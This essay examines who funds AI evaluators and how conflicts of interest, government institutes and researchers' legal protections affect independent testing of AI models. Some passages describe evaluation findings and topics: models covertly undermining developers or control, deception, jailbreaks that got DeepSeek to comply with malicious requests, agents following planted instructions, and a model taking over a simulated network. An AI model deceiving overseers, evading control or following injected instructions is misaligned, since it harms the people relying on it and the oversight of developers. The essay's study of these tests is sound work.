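Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, so evaluators can observe models during training and question staff.

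Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year from each, more than 13 times what METR sought from donors for 2026. But these are expected investments, not fees for evaluating Anthropic. Some of the money could pay for staff and tools that Accenture later uses for other clients, since both companies plan to work with other developers and evaluators.

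Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. The lack of alternatives is a fair reason to start with direct payment, but a weaker reason to continue it for five years, because Anthropic is one of the few companies rich enough to help start a pool.

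Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its model Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It earns money by helping other companies adopt the models that Faculty will test, and a damaging report could reduce those sales.

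The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators the same day Anthropic announced the deal. Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition about other significant business with the company. The forum also wants each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain publicly where they disagree. Anthropic moved closer to that in October, when it gave METR similar access.

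Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. Its revenue in the 2025 fiscal year was nearly $70 billion, so even $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of the total. But the people who write the reports work for Faculty, and some of them might lose their jobs if it lost the contract.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objected that the Forum's members are hardly independent. According to the paper, many of its twelve organisations belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The same people also appear on several of their boards. A METR board member was also a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. The chief executive of a group called Guidelight once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

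These ties are weaker than Accenture's, because former OpenAI employees no longer receive a salary from the company. The shared donors may matter more, since they could lead several evaluators to overlook the same dangers.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. They have different sources of money and different tasks:

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI | Source of money |
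|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Generally charges its clients a market rate |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | A company with its own analysis platform |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Donors, with no payment from AI companies |
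| Transluce | Check OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A nonprofit that takes no payment for this pilot |

All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if the report describes a security hole that an attacker could use, but less sense if the finding is that OpenAI skipped a test.

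Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. It must approve each member of the team, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

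Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests missed 2% of the deception by a released model and 30% by an internal one. The public would learn only about the 2%. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee could press OpenAI to act, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

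Apollo will publish two reports, the first on whether training rewards models for undermining control, and the second on tests, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

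Apollo also accepted a restriction on publishing what it learned in conversation. If, for example, an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, but it lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of the report. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could at least disclose the refusal.

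METR can set its own priorities within the training run and access that OpenAI agreed to. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says it looks like contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

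Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access.

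Refusing payment did not win Transluce the right to publish everything it finds, because OpenAI still controls the models and records.

### Apollo Research's case for charging

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their field should imitate larger, established industries. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It presents this as its policy until a better way of funding evaluators is available.

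Charging AI companies for tests keeps donors from subsidising rich companies. If a charity spends $300,000 of donated money on a test that an AI company would otherwise have had to buy, the company saves $300,000. For this reason, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models, charges at least as much as industry consultants. Fees can also let evaluators grow faster than donations would, and they leave donors' money for work that no company would commission.

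Apollo has published four rules from its internal policy on conflicts of interest:

- It does not accept work if the payment depends on the result.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

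The first rule stops a company from paying a bonus for a good report, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. If a company pays $300,000 for an evaluation whatever the result, but rehires the evaluator only after a favourable report, an unfavourable report still costs the evaluator the next $300,000 contract.

The second rule covers grants and investments, but not sales of other products. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so this could matter if a company it evaluates became a large customer. The four rules also set no waiting period for employees who leave to work for a client. Apollo describes the rules as only some details of its policy, and the unpublished part may cover both cases.

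### How Epoch AI failed to disclose its client

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private, because a model trained on the answers could score well without being able to solve the problems.

The first version of Epoch's paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in the paper at about the same time, but many contributors still did not know about it. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians had written problems without being told who was paying or who would see them.

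Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch then explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for about 50 solutions that Epoch held back as a check. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the material.

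There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that is weak evidence of cheating because OpenAI's December test used a different model, probably more computing power, and a different set of problems. The harm was to readers in December, who could not properly judge a striking result because they did not know that the company reporting it owned the questions and had most of the answers.

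Epoch AI now pledges to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI as a client for developing FrontierMath and for two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the data. It also lists Google DeepMind and xAI as clients for model evaluations. The page gives the amounts of most large donations but not of these contracts.

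According to the same page, most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations. One grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, has given it almost $48 million since 2022. This funding did not protect Epoch from a bad contract with one company. A rule against payments that depend on results would not have helped either, since nobody has alleged such a payment. Epoch needed the right to name its client from the start. Transluce used that right when it published its terms before beginning work at OpenAI.

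### Who pays auditors and rating agencies

Companies were paying for outside judgements of their finances long before AI companies began paying for evaluations. A company hires the accountants who audit its books, and a company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Researchers have studied whether the payment changes the judgement in both cases.

Credit ratings are an unusually good test because the agencies used to charge investors instead. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the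 gap disappeared.

A change in the economy would not easily explain this, since both agencies were rating the same bonds. The increase was also concentrated in bonds that would bring S&P larger fees or that had weaker credit, where the issuer most needed help. The study is strong evidence that the payer affected the rating, though it does not prove that S&P's new ratings were wrong, because its old ones could have been too harsh.

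*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors read descriptions of accounting decisions. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group was about 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules. If 50 out of 100 auditors in the investor group had approved a decision, about 65 out of 100 in the company group would have.

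No real fee depended on the answers, so the auditors were probably not lying to keep a client. They seem to have interpreted ambiguous evidence from their imagined employer's point of view. The bias could be weaker in real audits because auditors have legal duties and a reputation to protect, or stronger because they could lose a real client.

AI evaluation leaves plenty of room for this kind of bias. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated varied widely between reasonable analyses, and a paid evaluator could choose the estimate its client preferred without inventing anything. Paid evaluators can still be critical. Michael Horowitz attacked law firms that his own funder supported, although he was not hoping to be hired again by those firms.

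### Four conflicts of interest

An evaluator can depend on the company it tests for repeat business, sales of other services, future jobs for its employees and the value of its investments. A rule that deals with one of these may do nothing about the others.

**Losing a client.** Larch, the hypothetical evaluator with eight staff, might cost $4 million a year to run. If one AI company paid $2 million of that and a report angered it, four people could lose their jobs. Larch could take no more than 10% of its income, or $400,000, from any one company. It could also ask for a multiyear contract that the company could not cancel because of a finding. A whole industry of evaluators would struggle to follow the 10% limit because only a few companies build the most capable models, whereas an accounting firm can replace a lost client from among thousands. The stronger remedy is for somebody else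 to choose and pay the evaluator.

**Selling other services.** In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The evidence for this rule is less clear than the scandal suggests. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied American companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a company might fail. Auditors may have more room for leniency in smaller judgements, though, because such a warning is a serious step that outsiders can later check.

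Under the Forum's ban on other significant business, Accenture would have to give up either the evaluation or much of its other work with Claude. A separate unit with its own budget and managers would be a weaker safeguard. Faculty could report a problem without losing its own sales, but Accenture's leaders would still care about the partnership.

AI companies hire the same people as evaluators do, and often pay them in shares, so evaluators may hope for a job at a company they test. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts had inflated their ratings of companies they later joined. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general optimism is unlikely to explain the difference.

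The usual safeguard is a waiting period before an evaluator may join a company they have tested, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include one. The period would need to be long enough to make the prospect of a job less tempting, but not so long that nobody wants to become an evaluator. Rules about the evaluation organisation's finances would not help, because the job would benefit the employee personally.

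An evaluator who owns shares in a company may lose money by criticising it. A similar conflict can arise when the evaluator's own shareholders invest in the companies it evaluates, even if its analysts do not. Moody's once had two large shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, that also invested in companies it rated. *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated the bonds of important companies in those portfolios more favourably than S&P did.

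Apollo's recusal rule deals with shares owned by an employee, but it could not deal with shares owned by the organisation. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that the gains would give it more money if AI became more important, which is when its work would matter most. Small holdings in many companies give Epoch little reason to favour any one of them, but they do give it a modest stake in the industry as a whole. An evaluator could avoid that stake by selling its AI shares and accepting a lower return if the industry boomed.

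## Government evaluation institutes in Britain and the United States

Governments can pay evaluators out of taxes, so the evaluators don't need fees from AI companies or gifts from people who own shares in them. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced AI in November 2023. Both have tested models before release, but neither has a legal right to do so.

| | Britain | United States |
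|---|---|---|
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Parent body | The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister | NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department |
| Basis in law | None of its own | None of its own, though a House committee backed a bill in June 2026 |
| Money | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million set aside by Congress in 2024 |
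| Companies that have agreed to cooperate | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |

### What a state can offer

The ordinary budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is more than five times what METR sought from donors for 2026. The institute also reports having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. An evaluator with its own computers can run large experiments on models that anyone can download, without asking an AI company for free tokens.

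In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is generous for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay. The standard American federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000. But the state funds these salaries, so a critical report does not put anyone's wages at risk as it could at Faculty or Apollo.

A state also has secrets that help with testing. A private evaluator can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon, but it can't compare the answer with a classified design to check whether the model got the difficult parts right. The British institute works with the country's intelligence and security agencies, and its interim director in early 2026 had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, which intercepts communications. But the institute may be unable to publish its most worrying results.

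### Access by invitation

In March 2025 the British institute's director said that companies let it test unreleased models, although no regulation required them to, because they wanted to learn about dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That is a sensible reason to cooperate, but it is weakest when a company expects to learn something it would rather others did not know.

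The institute lost access in September 2026 for a different reason. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. About two weeks later, news emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, so that American computer systems could be secured first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official defending the request "because they're American companies".

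On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But when asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

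The institute's budget, staff and expertise did not change during those weeks. Four months earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to have tested Mythos and Fable before their release. Public funding meant that it did not need the companies' money, but it still needed their permission and, as it turned out, their government's.

The American arrangements are voluntary too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finished the detailed framework, which covers models' hacking abilities, in August, but CBS News' *White House framework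 for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the White House had not published it. Without the text, the public can't check whether companies are doing what they agreed to.

The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure the US government can put on companies. Earlier in 2026, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that knows the government can do this has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request. British ministers have much less leverage over a company based in San Francisco.

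Neither institute needs permission to test open models, whose developers let anyone download them. In one study, the British institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute could publish such studies even if every American company stopped cooperating, though it would learn about the most capable models only after their release.

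### New names and new bosses

Both institutes originally had "AI Safety Institute" in their names. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said the new name better described what the staff had always done, and that their work did not focus on freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias.

Some people suspected that Britain was trying to please the Trump administration, which disliked the word "safety". The only evidence for this is the timing, as Vice President JD Vance had criticised excessive concern about AI safety at a summit in Paris a few days earlier. The documented changes are more modest. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and it kept working on the danger of people losing control of AI systems. In 2026 its research areas still included alignment (whether AI systems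 behave as intended) and the effects of AI on society.

The American institute changed more. When the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department told CAISI to concentrate on risks such as hacking and biological weapons and to assess foreign AI systems. It also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a task unrelated to finding out whether a model is dangerous.

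Neither institute has had stable leadership since. Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The administration finished its testing framework about two weeks later, so his departure evidently did not stop that project. The effect of his departure on CAISI's ability to recruit or keep technical staff is unknown.

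In Britain, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split up the science department that had housed the institute. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. By September it had a new director, Henry de Zoete. That month Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair.

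During these changes, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee asked in July for a meeting with the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when its members would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but nobody has shown that it did, or that it delayed any tests. The episode does suggest that even a publicly owned institute can be hard to hold to account.

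### Two published evaluations

In April 2026 the British institute published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Others simulated a whole attack on a company. In the main simulation, a model had to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute thought this would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

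Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The result therefore showed that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network, but not whether it could take over a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

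Within days of the findings, British ministers cited the institute's analysis in an open letter warning business leaders about AI and hacking, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). METR can also publish warnings, but it can't issue them in a minister's name.

The evaluation is weaker evidence of the institute's independence. Anthropic had already restricted the model because of its hacking ability, so it had little reason to object to a report confirming that ability. The institute has not published any contract showing whether Anthropic could read a draft or ask for changes. In January 2026 the government would not tell Parliament which companies had given the institute early access to their latest models. METR and Transluce are much more open about their terms, even though they are private organisations.

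CAISI's best-known evaluation didn't have this problem, because the company it tested, DeepSeek, was Chinese and took no part. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models, so CAISI could download them and run them on its own servers.

The American models did better on most tasks, especially in programming and hacking. The gap in security was larger. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as those built on the American models.

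DeepSeek could not influence the text, but the American government had a strong interest in the result. The administration had instructed CAISI to study Chinese models, and Lutnick announced the findings by saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the numbers wrong. Anybody with enough computing power can download the same models and repeat the tests, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to come from a few generous marking decisions. Bias is more likely in the choice of subject. An institute that publishes the faults of its country's rivals, but tells its own companies about theirs in private, can be accurate every time and still mislead readers about which models are safe.

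### Paying evaluators without employing them

Governments can also fund outside evaluators. The British institute, one of METR's funders, has committed more than £15 million to grants for outside researchers. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so small evaluators don't have to build their own.

A grant usually lets the recipient choose its methods and publish its results, but the funder still picks the subject. The British institute's main grant programme, for example, pays for alignment research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed to that programme, so recipients may be receiving company support indirectly even though a public body runs the competition.

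The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the European Union's AI Act, buys work through contracts instead, like the one it has with METR. In 2025 it advertised about €9 million in contracts, in six lots on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it and fine a company that refuses. An evaluator working for the Commission could therefore test a model without an invitation from its developer. Neither the British nor the American institute can promise that.

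A contract gives the government more control than a grant does. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical evaluator, won a €600,000 contract to test whether models could help hackers attack hospitals. The government would set the questions and the deadline, and might own the report. If Larch found that a model the government already used gave hackers the most help, it might need permission to publish. Larch should settle its publication rights before it signs, as Epoch AI learned to do with its corporate clients.

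### Testing an industry the government promotes

Several proposals would give the institutes a firmer basis in law. Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier British plan to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The campaign group ControlAI wants to use the institute as the basis for an independent regulator. Ministers rejected such powers in 2025, arguing that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. By October 2026 Narayan was promising to legislate "wherever necessary", without committing to new powers for the institute.

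The American bill is less ambitious. It would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A later administration could not abolish CAISI with a memo. But the authorisation would only permit spending, and Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. Presidents have asked Congress to close the Legal Services Corporation even though it is also established by statute.

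A budget fixed for five years would help more. A minister angered by a report could not cut the institute's funding the following spring, and the institute could offer staff longer contracts. The minister could still replace the director or privately ask for a milder summary.

He might well want one, because the same government is trying to attract AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the institute's extra £120 million alongside £60 million more for a fund that invests in British AI firms. It also announced a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million of credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the government could lose this support if its own testers embarrass the two companies.

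There is no public evidence that a British minister has softened or suppressed an evaluation, and the institute's staff have published findings about several companies' models. The American conflict is more visible because it is part of CAISI's official mission. The government also competes with companies for staff, and several of the British institute's leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their experience is much of what makes the institute good, but it also means that public employees could be tempted by job offers like those described in the research on credit analysts.

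The United States faced a similar conflict with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government could do the same here by giving its evaluators their own board, a multi-year budget and a legal right to publish without a minister's approval.

Separation would have drawbacks. Companies may be frank with the British institute partly because it can't punish them, and security agencies may share less with a body further from the centre of government. A legal power to demand access would make the companies' goodwill less important. But it would not have settled the dispute of September 2026, because Britain can't easily compel an American company to send it an unreleased model against the US government's wishes. Britain could refuse to let the company sell the model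 there until the institute had tested it, if ministers were prepared to let British businesses go without it in the meantime.

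## Researchers who test AI systems without a contract

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, but even governments need an invitation to test an unreleased one. Academics, journalists and volunteers test released models without signing an evaluation contract, so the AI company can't choose their subject, read their drafts or redact their findings. However, it can close their accounts and may be able to sue them.

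### What outsiders can and cannot see

Public access is enough to find serious flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples. Researchers have got around safeguards by writing in languages that are rare in a model's training data, and have removed safeguards by using the companies' own services for customising models. A journalist or a student in a university clinic could run simpler tests, such as checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Polish than in English.

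Models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, are easier to study because no company can close a researcher's account or change the model during a test. But researchers also want to test the products that most people use, and many of those run only on the companies' computers.

*Under the radar?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) explains that the public version of a model often includes software that filters its inputs and outputs. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 100 times for help making a poison and gets 100 refusals. The model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the requests, and the researcher usually can't tell which. If it was the filter, the model could still help an employee or a thief who had the unfiltered version.

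Outsiders also can't see how other people use a chatbot. Unlike many social media posts, conversations with a chatbot are private, so only the company can count how many of them encourage self-harm. Outsiders can't examine unreleased models or internal records either, unless they have employee-like access, as METR does at Anthropic.

### Closed accounts and legal threats

The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus found what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made a suspended account hard to replace, and the lost subscriptions could soon add up to hundreds of dollars. In its terms of service, Midjourney warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come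 find You and collect that money from You".

Southen is one of Longpre's co-authors, so this description comes partly from the person affected. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts during public interest research. It omits most details to protect the researchers, so it is hard to judge how often this happened or whether the companies had good reasons.

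The companies' terms of service generally allowed them to close these accounts. The terms banned many of the methods that safety researchers use, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Contracts can restrict ordinary customers too. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up whose licence would have barred a leading law school from any "test or review" of its product. The school had the clause removed, but only in last-minute negotiations.

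Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation, and a company might argue that a researcher who broke its terms had no authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover tests for bias or harmful advice, which have little to do with computer security.

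OpenAI made a similar argument in court when the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement. It tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Most of the other legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from computer security and social media. The evidence that AI researchers lose accounts is therefore stronger than the evidence that companies sue them.

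The possibility of a lawsuit can still change what people study. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they might choose milder tests or share their findings only with friends. These were informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway. The problem could be smaller than their accounts suggest, because they wanted better protection, or larger, because the conversations left out anyone who had been frightened off.

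### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. The second, which they call a technical safe harbour, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise such researchers' accounts, and to restore any account suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, avoid damaging systems and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for up to 90 days to give the company time to fix it. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could review suspensions.

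More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research", although its scope was unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by some of the same researchers, still found that none of the seven companies they had examined offered comprehensive protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI. It thought the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control of their own services, rather than copyright law.

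Researchers also need to know whom to tell about a flaw. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that testers of conventional software have established rules about whom to notify and when, but that his procedure for AI was to write a paper and post it online. If he found a flaw in a model that hundreds of other companies had built into their products, it wasn't clear whether he should tell only the developer or the other companies too.

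*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. Each AI company would accept reports about any kind of flaw and give legal protection to the people who send them. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, which would help when a trick that defeats one company's safeguards also works on its competitors' models.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to bypass safeguards or produce unintended outputs. A company that adopts it should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. But companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes. Companies also decide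 which of their systems the AI safe harbour covers.

A safe harbour makes it safer to test a public product, but doesn't give a researcher anything new to look at.

### A European right to data

The closest thing to a legal right of access is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 40 applies to services that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It sets different rules for public and non-public data.

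| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts that any user can see | Records of which posts users reported |
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who may apply | Researchers with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who receives the request | The company | A national regulator |

All applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as a threat to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Applicants for non-public data must promise to publish their results free of charge. An evaluator that sells tests to AI companies might not count as independent of commercial interests, but a university normally would.

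The regulator in the country where the company has its European base decides whether to grant requests for non-public data, normally within 80 working days. For most of the large services, that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves a request, it orders the company to provide the data and the documents needed to understand them. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the company can ask for changes or propose mediation, but the regulator has the final say. Commercial secrecy does not automatically justify a refusal, but it may lead the regulator to add precautions, such as making the researchers work on a secure system from which they can't copy anything.

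### Slow approvals and a fine

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give a candid account of applying. They were part of a three-person team from two Dutch universities that wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the application website opened, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

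In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the researchers' application because it failed five of seven conditions. They had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They also had not adequately justified the amount of data they requested or explained their security. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion did not bind the Irish one.

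The two authors mostly blame themselves for treating the application like one for a research grant. They now describe it as "an institutional application with a researcher's face" that needs lawyers and security staff from the start. That advice is useful to a large university, but most volunteers and many small charities could not follow it.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later, they had approved none, said Katrin Weller, a researcher who helps others apply, in a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. She also found the catalogues in which companies list their available data superficial, so applicants have to guess what to ask for.

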